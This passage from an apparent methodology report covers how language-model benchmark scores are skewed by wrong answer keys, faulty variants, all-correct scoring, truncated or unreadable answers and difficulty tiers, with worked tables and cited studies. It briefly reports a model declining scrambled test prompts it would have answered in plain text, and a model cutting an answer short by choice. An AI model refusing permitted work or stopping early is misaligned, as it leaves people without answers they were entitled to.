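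Models still lose more points when the text is damaged, when instructions conflict, and on a minority of individual questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.5's overall score fell by 0.9 points with the nonsense text, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 11 points. In smaller open models, adding blank space or quotation marks around a prompt can still lower the score by more than the difference between two neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

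## Faulty variants and strict scoring rules

An edit can also spoil a question. If a generator adds the sentence about giving half of the remaining rolls to the staff but keeps the old answer key, 18, the scorer will mark the correct answer, 9, as wrong. If it changes "sells 30 rolls" to "sells 30 rolls a day", the question has no definite answer, because the number of days isn't given.

The cost is easy to work out. If a solver is right on a share a of the questions and a share e of the keys are wrong, it scores about a(1 − e). (This ignores the rare cases in which a solver's mistake happens to match a wrong key.)

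| True accuracy | Score with 2% of keys wrong | Score with 8% of keys wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 5.9 points |
| 95% | 93.1% | 87.4% | 5.7 points |
| 70% | 68.6% | 64.4% | 4.2 points |
| 40% | 39.2% | 36.8% | 2.4 points |

If 2% of the original keys and 8% of the variants' keys are wrong, a solver that is right 95% of the time scores almost 6 points lower on the variants, even though it solves both equally well. Wrong keys also lower the strongest models' scores the most, whereas most real weaknesses affect those models less. At 95% accuracy with 8% of keys wrong, 60% of the solver's recorded mistakes are correct answers marked wrong. An ambiguous question with two equally natural readings lowers the score about half as much as a wrong key, since the solver will pick the keyed reading about half the time.

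### How many keys are wrong

The best-studied case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. For an earlier review, MMLU-Redux, experts rechecked part of the test and corrected the wrong answer keys they found. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 of its MMLU questions with that review, of which the experts had labelled 9 (2.4%) as flawed.

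In a preprint of December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for errors in MMLU's answer keys by comparing the keys with the answers of 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key, on 69 of 5,406 questions. The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and six remained unresolved. One question was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer in the key was that both fall. The models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, since the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

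MMLU-Redux had already found 34 of the 63 wrong keys, so the other 29 were new. But in the same set of questions, it had also corrected 51 keys that the models did not unanimously disagree with. Unanimous disagreement thus found only 40% of the 85 errors known from the expert review. If it found the same share of all wrong keys, about 160 keys are wrong, or 3% of the questions. The true number may be higher, since people and models are both more likely to notice blatant errors.

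Those 12 models all gave the same answer to each of the 69 disputed questions, so these questions can't change the models' order. Wrong answer keys distort a ranking only on questions where the models disagree, and checking for unanimous answers can't find those errors.

Agreement among models doesn't always mean the key is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. The agreed answer differed from the key on 13% to 22% of these questions in three benchmarks, and on 79% in the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of those keys may be wrong, but key errors are unlikely to explain all the mismatches. Yue and Vance had better reason to suspect the key, because they used models from three companies on a test that is easy for such models.

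*From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 questions from a medical benchmark. The model answered each question itself and then judged the published answer key, without seeing how any of the 12 tested models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, examined every objection.

| Questions | Number audited | Objections upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 12 models | 107 | 65 |
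| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 |
| Solved by all 12 models | 60 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 upheld objections concerned a wrong answer key. In 63 cases the question was ambiguous or flawed, in 37 another option was just as defensible, and in three the key was out of date. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and hardly changed the models' ranking.

The result for the 60 solved questions is a weaker control than it looks. A language model will rarely reject a key that matches the answers of 12 other language models, so those questions don't show how often the auditor wrongly rejects the key of a hard but sound question. The rise in scores was also nearly guaranteed, because the audit concentrated on questions that models had missed.

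Official examinations may have fewer errors in their answer keys. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) found 31,312 groups of repeated questions in Taiwanese examination papers, and only two groups had keys that truly contradicted each other. This measures consistency rather than correctness, since an examiner can repeat the same mistake. In another dataset, the researchers mistakenly compared answer letters instead of answer texts and counted 322 conflicts, all but one of which came from options printed in a different order. Shuffling a benchmark's options without updating the key will create the same problem.

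Generated variants have far more errors before they are corrected. About 19% of GPT-4's drafts for GSM-Plus broke the rules, averaged over the eight kinds of edit. Human annotators corrected those drafts, but many newer pipelines have no human review. When people checked Faghih and colleagues' finished paraphrases, they disagreed with the automatic checks in 2% to 8% of cases. An audit that finds no errors can still miss some, as the false statement in PutnamGAP shows.

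### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute over faulty test items began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple, several of whose researchers had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models puzzles that can grow to any size while the rules stay the same. Two of the four puzzles became the focus of the argument:

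- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. It may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

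The model wrote a list of moves, and a program carried them out. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to about zero. The drop began at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, and most models failed River Crossing with as few as three pairs. Near the drop, the models also began to write less, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well the models can reason.

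*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, raised several objections. The clearest is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The original experiments included such puzzles, so a model that correctly recognised that they were impossible scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models were already failing at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. The impossible puzzles therefore made the collapse look more complete than it was, but they didn't cause it.

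Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. A 64,000-token answer has room for the 12-disk solution at about 10 tokens per move, and the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier draft put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, because it assumed that they rewrite the full list of moves after every step. Lawsen corrected this and concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He now argues that models choose to stop early, and cites one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But stopping early would not produce illegal moves, and in the eight-disk puzzle, which needs 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

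Strict marking might have produced the collapse by itself, because errors add up over moves as they do over the steps of a word problem. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve 97% of puzzles with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, which looks like a collapse on a graph.

However, the errors don't fit this explanation well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. A model that does so 95% of the time, and is equally reliable at every move, would complete all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle about two-thirds of the time and wouldn't usually fail as early as move 50. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but sometimes fewer than 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable, so strict marking explains only part of the fall in scores.

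Lawsen also asked several models to answer with a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise that the models must have seen many times, so writing it shows that they know the method but not that they can carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues had put the algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Together, these results suggest that the models had trouble carrying out a method they already knew.

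In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. For Tower of Hanoi, they had the model produce only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with only four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly.

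In River Crossing, the researchers used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back for the next, so every actor stays with their own agent and the solver repeats the same trip. The hardest settings had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where this method doesn't work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a test that raises only that number may become easier or impossible instead of harder.

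Gemini also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues used for their puzzles with two and three pairs. Their models really did fail at three pairs, but Gemini, a stronger model from the same year, did not.

Blocks World, another of the four puzzles, has a milder fault. The prompt asked for the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks, but the grader accepted any valid way. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions did more work than the grader required.

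### Answers that nobody reads

Graders also mark some answers wrong without judging their content. This can happen when the model refuses to answer, hits its output limit before reaching a conclusion, or gives its answer in a format the grading program can't read.

Evaluators treat unreadable answers in different ways, and this choice can affect scores more than the choice of model. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about teaching young children to read, Claude Sonnet 5 read the multiple-choice answers from which a program could not extract the chosen letter. The paper gives the counts before and after this step, so we can also work out what the score would have been if unreadable answers had counted as wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the program could not read 40 of 137 answers in English.

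| Treatment of the 40 unreadable answers | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 52 of 97 | 53.6% |
| Counted as wrong | 52 of 137 | 38.0% |
| Read by another model | 67 of 137 | 48.9% |

Most of this model's unreadable answers were wrong but 15 were right, so leaving them out makes its score too high and counting them all as wrong makes it too low. The program could read every answer from about nine in ten of the tested models, so this choice doesn't affect their scores.

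When a benchmark sets a short limit on answer length, a model can lose points for being wordy even if it knows the answer. In an MMLU run described in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models had only 16 tokens for each answer, and an answer without a readable letter counted as wrong. Most answers without a readable letter came from models that ran out of tokens in the middle of a wordy reply. Some of these models had learned to be wordy from the small model whose answers served as examples in their training.

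The company that runs the model can also cut answers short. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested GLM-4.6 through 15 providers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored about 80% through some providers and less than 40% through others. Epoch AI found empty and truncated responses, token limits lower than advertised, and settings that the provider had not passed on correctly. If researchers take the original score from a developer's own report and run the variants through an outside provider, this difference will appear as a gap between the original and the variants.

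Even with the same provider and output limit, truncation may lower scores more on the variants than on the originals, because harder or longer questions lead to longer answers. If the limit cuts off 1% of the answers to the originals and 6% of the answers to the variants, that difference alone can produce a gap of about 5 points. Refusals can also widen the gap when a model declines scrambled prompts that it would have answered in plain text, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the altered AIME problems. Researchers can separate missing answers from wrong ones by reporting the share of missing answers for both sets of questions and rerunning the truncated ones with a higher limit.

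### Requiring every version to be right

A strict scoring rule can lower a score even if every question is sound and the grader reads every answer. Suppose a model answers five versions of each of ten questions. It gets six questions right in all five versions, two in four versions and two in only one, which makes 40 correct answers out of 50. The same answers produce three quite different scores:

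- The average accuracy is 80%.
- The worst-variant accuracy is the model's score on whichever version of the test it finds hardest. If three of its ten mistakes fall in the first version, and no other version has more, this is 70%.
- The all-correct score is 60%, because only six questions are right in every version.

Some researchers instead score each question by the model's worst answer across its versions. If the model answers each version once, this equals the all-correct score, because the worst answer is right only if all the answers are.

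The all-correct score falls quickly as the number of versions grows. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of five independent versions, it gets all five right only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time. Scores on real benchmarks are higher because the model finds some questions easy and has almost no chance on others. It gets every version of the easy questions right, and failing all five versions of a hard question lowers the score no more than failing one. Each pool in the next table has an average accuracy of 70%.

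| Chance of a correct answer | All-correct score with five versions |
|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 17% |
| 90% on half of the questions, 50% on the rest | 31% |
| 100% on half of the questions, 40% on the rest | 51% |
| 100% on 70% of the questions, 0% on the rest | 70% |

The all-correct score therefore adds information to the average. If the average is 70% and the all-correct score is close to that, the model reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. If the all-correct score is instead close to 17%, the model is unreliable on nearly every question.

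*VAR-MATH* (2025) applies this rule to competition mathematics. It turns problems into templates, fills in different values, and gives credit only if the model solves every version, so memorising or guessing one answer is not enough. As with Srivastava and colleagues' versions of MATH, part of any drop from an ordinary score comes from the rule itself.

Faulty variants can lower an all-correct score much more than they lower an average. If 2% of variants have a wrong answer key, and the faults are spread at random, about 10% of groups of five contain at least one faulty variant. If 8% are faulty, 34% of groups do, and a perfect solver can score no more than 66%. The loss is smaller if the faults cluster, for instance because one bad template spoils all five of its versions.

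### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around this kind of scoring. It tests whether models can answer very easy questions every time. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four closely related prompts, some with text only and some with pictures. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

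On single attempts, the five best of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98%. When they had to be right consistently on all four prompts of a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among the 12 models that the researchers present as representative, the lowest score was 18.6%. Each of the top five got at least one correct answer in every family.

The stricter score covers repeated runs as well as different prompts, and the figures reflect this. A model that is right 96% of the time makes four mistakes per 100 answers. If each family involved only four answers, those mistakes could spoil at most 16% of families, but the lowest-scoring of the top five models failed on 19.5%. If the rule requires, say, four correct runs of each of the four prompts, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass only 61% of families. The actual scores are far higher, so the mistakes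 must be concentrated in a minority of families. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with those tasks than with text.

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the most lenient and strictest family scores the "Family Reliability Gap". It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Unlike the gap between an original benchmark and its variants, it compares two ways of scoring the same answers. It can't be negative, and it tends to grow with the number of attempts for any model that makes occasional mistakes, so figures from benchmarks with different family sizes or numbers of runs are not comparable.

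The questions are also not a representative sample of easy questions. A prompt could seed a family only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered it incorrectly at least once in four tries. Reviewers also kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the top models, which scored 85.8% on these questions, would presumably do better on easy questions in general.

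The choice of seeds also affects comparisons over time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress by frontier models over the previous six months. Some progress is likely, but the benchmark was selected against the five panel models, not their successors. A new model that is no better overall but makes mistakes on different questions would score higher than the panel models did.

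### When an all-correct score is the right measure

The right score depends on how people will use the model. If 100 customers each ask one question, a model with 70% average accuracy answers about 70 of them correctly, regardless of how it would have handled other wordings. But if a company uses the model to fill in five similar fields on every tax form, and one wrong field makes the form useless, the all-correct score is the right one. The same is true when nobody checks the output and a rare mistake would have serious consequences.

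An all-correct score is also useful when guesses are often right. Someone guessing among four options gets a single question right 25% of the time, but gets all five versions of it right only about 0.1% of the time if the options are independently reshuffled. Gardner and colleagues' contrast consistency, which requires a model to answer every example in a set correctly, has a similar advantage over accuracy.

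Measuring how much the changes themselves lower an all-correct score requires a baseline with the same number of attempts. For example, a model might score 70% on the originals and get all five variants right for 12% of the questions, an apparent loss of 58 points. If it would get all five right for 17% of the questions when the variants were only harmless rewordings, the scoring rule accounts for 53 of those points and the changes for only 5.

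## How difficulty tiers are assigned

Some causes of a gap affect easy questions most and others affect hard ones most, but an overall score doesn't show the difference. Researchers can look for it by sorting the questions into difficulty tiers and computing the gap within each tier. The results depend on how they sort, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

| Way of sorting | What it measures | How it can misorder items for a language model |
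|---|---|---|
| Expert label, such as MATH's levels 1 to 5 | how hard a problem is for people, in an expert's judgement | A grade-school story with seven-digit numbers still counts as easy, though numbers that large defeat some small models. |
| Position in a contest | the organisers' forecast before anyone has sat the paper | A late problem that the model remembers from training is easier for it than an early one that is new. |
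| Contest rating | how contestants did under a time limit | A problem that takes a lot of routine code gets a high rating because contestants run out of time, but a model can write the code quickly. |
| Structural count, such as steps or files edited | the amount of work in one known solution | A small edit can be hard to place in a large software project. |
| Human solving time | how long a competent person needs | Adding 200 prices takes a person far longer than naming the colour of a letter on a neon sign, but a model that can run code may find the sum easier. |
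| Success rates of models | how often a particular group of models solves the item | A question that most of the group has memorised looks easy, but may be hard for a model that has never seen it. |

These tiers measure difficulty only roughly, even for people. Hendrycks and colleagues set MATH's levels separately within each subject, so a level 5 prealgebra problem may be easier than a level 3 intermediate algebra problem.

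A contest site's records can also supply tiers. For *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected wrong programs from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and had models write an input that would make each program fail. Codeforces reports which of its numbered tests a program failed, and the researchers treated a higher number as a sign of a subtler mistake. Success rates fell from easy to medium to hard for 17 of the 19 models. Gemma-3-12B, one of the two exceptions, scored 35.7%, 31.9% and 33.3%, and the small rise from medium to hard could be chance. But the test number also depends on the order of the tests. A program that obviously can't handle large inputs will pass every early test if those tests are small.

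### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates difficulty from results instead of judgement. It comes from educational testing, and its simplest version, the Rasch model, places each solver's ability θ and each item's difficulty b on one scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b,

where p is the chance that the solver gets the item right. The log-odds of success therefore equal ability minus difficulty. For a model with ability 1, three items might look like this:

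| Difficulty | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −2 | 12% |

An item's difficulty is the ability at which a solver has an even chance of answering it correctly. Predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. Difficulties from two separate analyses are therefore comparable only if the analyses share some items or solvers.

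The method needs a table of right and wrong answers from many solvers of varied ability. If the abilities are already known, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over the solvers), where p is each solver's chance of getting the item right. With 35 solvers who each have a 50% chance, the standard error is 0.34, so a solver with a predicted chance of 50% could plausibly have a true chance between 34% and 66%. With 300 such solvers, the range narrows to between 44% and 56%. If all 35 solvers get an item right, we can tell that it is easy for this group but can't estimate how easy.

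The Rasch model also assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every language model. If one language model is better at algebra and another at geometry, or if only one of them has memorised an item, no single difficulty value b fits both.

### Do people and models find the same items hard?

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult four sets of exam questions were for 21 language models, based on the models' answers. They compared these estimates with difficulty values from tests on students. The rank correlation between the two (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) ranged from 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam to 0.39 on the math section of the SAT, an American college admission test.

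Most of the clear mismatches were questions that were hard for people but easy for models. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70.4% were solved by over 90% of the models. For SAT Math the figure was 32.2%. Questions that were in the easiest third for people but that most models failed made up at most 1.3% on any exam. A "hard" tier based on the medical students' results would therefore consist largely of questions that nearly every model answers correctly.

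The correlations are low partly because the exams were easy for the models. More than 90% of the models correctly answered each of 75.6% of the medical questions, so their answers provide almost no information about how those questions rank by difficulty. Agreement might be higher on questions that are hard for both groups.

Asking models to judge difficulty does not solve the problem. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with difficulty for humans, and GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one point. The ratings also poorly predicted the model's own mistakes: a question it failed was rated harder than one it solved only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a reason for caution about DeepSeek-V4-Flash's difficulty ratings in PutnamGAP, although comparing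 two versions of one problem may be easier than rating a single question.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that models preserve the human order of difficulty much better on some subjects and tests than on others. It cites a study by Brant and colleagues in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national test with 1,031 questions.

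### Predicting difficulty from a task's structure

Structural measures don't require anyone to attempt the task first. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) used 45,769 coding tasks that an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted 4.8 times on average. They took 54 measurements of each task's reference patch, software project and prompt, and trained a program to predict from these whether any attempt would succeed. In 86% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved task, the program gave the solved task the higher chance of success.

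The most useful measurements were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate places edited and the distance between those places. The program was right only 60% of the time when it used measurements of the prompt alone, though the wording mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. Sorting tasks by patch size would have misplaced some of them. For example, the agent failed the task with the lowest predicted chance of success, 1.3%, which needed only a moderate amount of editing but belonged to a project with an unusually large number of top-level folders.

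The 86% may be too high for new projects. Al-Haque and Johnson tested the program on tasks outside its training data, but those tasks could come from the same projects as the training tasks. With about 29 tasks per project, the program could partly have learnt which projects the agent does well on. Al-Haque and Johnson also point out that an agent that finds files differently might do poorly on different tasks.

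Counting the operations in an arithmetic task is simpler, but it misses a lot. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) edited a step in such tasks and checked whether a model's answer changed as it should. GLM-5.3's answers did so 7.4 percentage points more often on the tasks it had originally answered correctly than on all tasks. If those tasks are easier, a good measure of difficulty should explain much of this difference. The number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the difference for GLM-5.3, and as little as 21.9% for other models. The rest may come from kinds of difficulty that the count misses, or from something else.

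### Tiers built from the model's own answers

Models' success rates are the most direct guide to which items are hard for a model, but they mislead if the same answers are used both to sort the items into tiers and to score the model. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving every item in a benchmark, and the same chance on every variant, so all the items are equally hard for it. A researcher runs it four times on the originals and calls an item easy if all four answers are right, medium if two or three are right, and hard otherwise. The model then scores 100% on the easy originals and about 60% on their variants, even though the variants are no harder.

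| Tier | Share of items | Score on originals, same four runs | Score on variants | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13% | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| Medium | 69% | 62.5% | 60% | 2.5 points |
| Hard | 18% | 21% | 60% | −39 points |

The selection effect alone makes the model seem to fail on variants of easy items and do surprisingly well on variants of hard ones. If the researcher sorts items by these four runs and scores the originals on four new ones, the expected score is 60% in every tier and the gaps disappear. With greedy decoding, the researcher has to sort by results from other models or on harmless rewordings instead.

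*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023), a study of image classifiers, sorts items by other models' results. An item's difficulty can be the average error of a group of other systems. For benchmarks that grow by collecting items on which existing systems fail, the paper requires that the systems in the group use techniques older than this process. Otherwise the benchmark would have influenced the systems used to measure its difficulty.

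The group of models used to assign tiers should not include the model being evaluated. Closely related models can also distort the tiers, because they may have memorised the same items. Group size matters too, since one lucky answer changes an item's success rate by 20 percentage points in a group of five models, but by about 3 in a group of 35.

Using separate runs or models to assign tiers removes the false gap, but some items still end up in the wrong tier by chance. This makes real differences between tiers look smaller than they are.

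### The ImageNet re-test

Noisy difficulty estimates can bias a comparison even when the estimates come from people. The clearest example comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered candidate images from the photo site Flickr and showed each one to at least ten online workers, who selected the images that showed a given object. The share of workers who selected an image, called its selection frequency, indicates how easy the image is to recognise. The researchers then chose 10,000 new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

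Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model on the original test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If the cause had been years of fitting models to the old test images, the later, better models should have lost the most. Instead, better models lost slightly less, and the models stayed in almost the same order. Two other selections from the same candidate images also supported the conclusion. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and it rose by 2.1 points on the images with the highest selection frequencies.

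Matching the frequencies had not made the two sets equally hard. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the difference to the small number of workers per image. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality check, while the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. If eight of ten workers select an image from each source, the Flickr image is more likely to be a poor one that was selected that often by chance.

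They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads each time. These look identical to the rigged coins, but another ten flips would show the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. Adjusting for the new measurements reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some noise remains even with 40 workers, and a standard correction for it reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Their final estimate, from a statistical model of the noise, was 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points thus came from the failed matching. The rest could come from other differences between the images or from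 some fitting to the old test.

Researchers can easily make the same mistake with questions for language models. Suppose a researcher writes many candidate questions, most of them harder than the originals, runs a few models on them and keeps the questions whose success rates match those of the originals. Some of the kept questions will be hard ones that the models happened to solve.

### Why a variant needs its own estimate

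A variant may belong in a different tier from its original. Hao and colleagues sorted their Putnam rewrites by the original problem's position in the contest, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash had rated nearly half of them as harder than their originals. In the Rasch example, the model with ability 1 has an 88% chance of solving an original of difficulty −1 but only a 50% chance of solving a variant of difficulty 1. If both count as easy, the model scores 38 points lower on "easy" variants than on "easy" originals, even though it does exactly as well as its ability predicts.

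Some variants are harder by design. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models. These estimates were used to train a program to predict from the text which of two questions is harder. A language model was then trained to write harder versions of existing questions, with the program's predictions as part of the reward. On rewritten problems from two American competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME, scores fell by an average of 21.73% of their original level. *RIDE* presents this as a sign of limited robustness, although the added difficulty could explain it. A rewritten AMC problem may be as hard as an original AIME problem, so its source is a poor guide to its tier.

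A different mix of tiers changes a model's overall score even if its accuracy in each tier stays the same. A model that solves 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones scores 70% on an even mix, but 58% if four-fifths of the items are hard. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues show that weighting the tiers by their original shares recovers the original score, provided that the hard items in the new set are typical of hard items in the old one, which may not be true of rewritten questions.

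To put variants and originals on one scale, researchers can give both to the same reference solvers and fit a single Rasch model. For each pair, the variant's difficulty minus the original's measures how much harder the edit made the question for those solvers. The solvers must not have memorised the originals, because that would make the originals look too easy, and researchers could then mistake the evaluated model's own memorisation for added difficulty. Models older than the benchmark won't have memorised it, but they may be too weak to solve either version. People who have not seen the questions are a better choice if they can solve a fair share of them.

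## How the gap changes from easy to hard tiers

Suppose a model solves 95% of easy items, 60% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. If the original benchmark is 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard, the model scores

0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 67.5%.

The same model scores 42% on an augmented version with 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard items. The gap is 25.5 points, although the model's accuracy in each tier is unchanged. This is a composition effect, a change in the overall score caused only by a different mix of difficulty tiers.

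Usually the mix and the accuracies change together:

| Tier | Share of originals | Accuracy on originals | Share of variants | Accuracy on variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 95% | 20% | 90% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 67.5% | 100% | 37.0% |

To separate losses within tiers from the effect of the harder mix, we can weight the accuracy on the variants in each tier by that tier's share of the originals, which gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 8 = 61.6%. Losses within tiers account for 5.9 points of the 30.5-point gap, and the harder mix accounts for the other 24.6.

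Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this reweighting on image classifiers. They made harder versions of three image collections by adding many of the hardest images, and sorted the images into five bins by difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained and tested on the original mix scored 77.1%, and one trained and tested on a harder mix scored 69.1%. The second network scored 76.7% on the original mix, so the harder test accounts for nearly all of the drop. Reweighting its results on the hard test predicted that it would score 76.4% on the original mix.

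Networks trained on the harder mixes were generally better than the original network in the hardest one or two bins and worse in the others, a pattern that was not visible in the overall scores.

The prediction failed in one case, where reweighting gave 78.8% for a simple network on pictures of clothing but the true score was 75.0%. The researchers had chosen that test's hard images so that every type of garment appeared equally often, so the images weren't typical of the hard ones in the original collection. Rewritten questions may be untypical in the same way.

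### Ceilings and floors

Even with the mix held constant, gaps in different tiers are hard to compare, because a score near 0% has little room to fall and a score near 100% changes little unless the edit is severe. Take an edit that lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.8 in every tier:

| Tier | Before | After | Gap in points | Relative drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 89.5% | 5.5 | 6% | 2.1 times |
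| Medium | 60% | 40.3% | 19.7 | 33% | 1.5 times |
| Hard | 10% | 4.8% | 5.2 | 52% | 1.1 times |

Which tier looks most brittle depends on the measure. The medium tier loses the most percentage points, the hard tier has the largest relative drop in accuracy, and the easy tier has the largest relative increase in errors. The edit lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount in all three tiers.

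Points are the right measure for deciding whether to use a model, since they show how many more answers will be wrong. Log-odds are better for asking whether an edit affects one tier more strongly than another, but they are infinite at 0% and 100% and very noisy nearby. A common remedy for the infinite values is to add half an item to both the right and the wrong answers. Even then, in a tier of 20 items, going from 20 correct answers to 19 lowers the log-odds by 1.15, while going from 11 to 10 lowers them by only 0.19. One unlucky answer in an easy tier can therefore look like a larger effect than the 0.8 in the example.

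When a model scores zero on the original tasks, no choice of scale makes the gap informative. In *MM-OptBench*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models turn a text and a picture, such as a map of delivery sites, into a working optimisation program. Three models specialised in mathematics solved none of the 780 tasks. No edit could have lowered their scores, so a gap of zero would not have shown that they were robust.

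Leading models often score near the ceiling on older benchmarks. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), which tests models on contest programming problems, the top three scored between 89.48% and 90.52% on September 1, 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. An easy tier with scores this high can still reveal faulty variants, but it does little to show which of the leading models is more robust.

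### What each cause predicts

The causes of a gap affect the tiers differently. In the next table, a is the accuracy the model would have on unseen, correctly marked questions of the original difficulty. The hard tier is now at 20% so that it has room to fall. The m(1 − a) formula comes from the section on memorised items. The formula for lenient tests follows in the same way, since a grader that accepts a share f of wrong answers raises the original score by f(1 − a).

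| Cause | Gap | a = 95% | a = 60% | a = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised a quarter of the originals | m(1 − a) | 1.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
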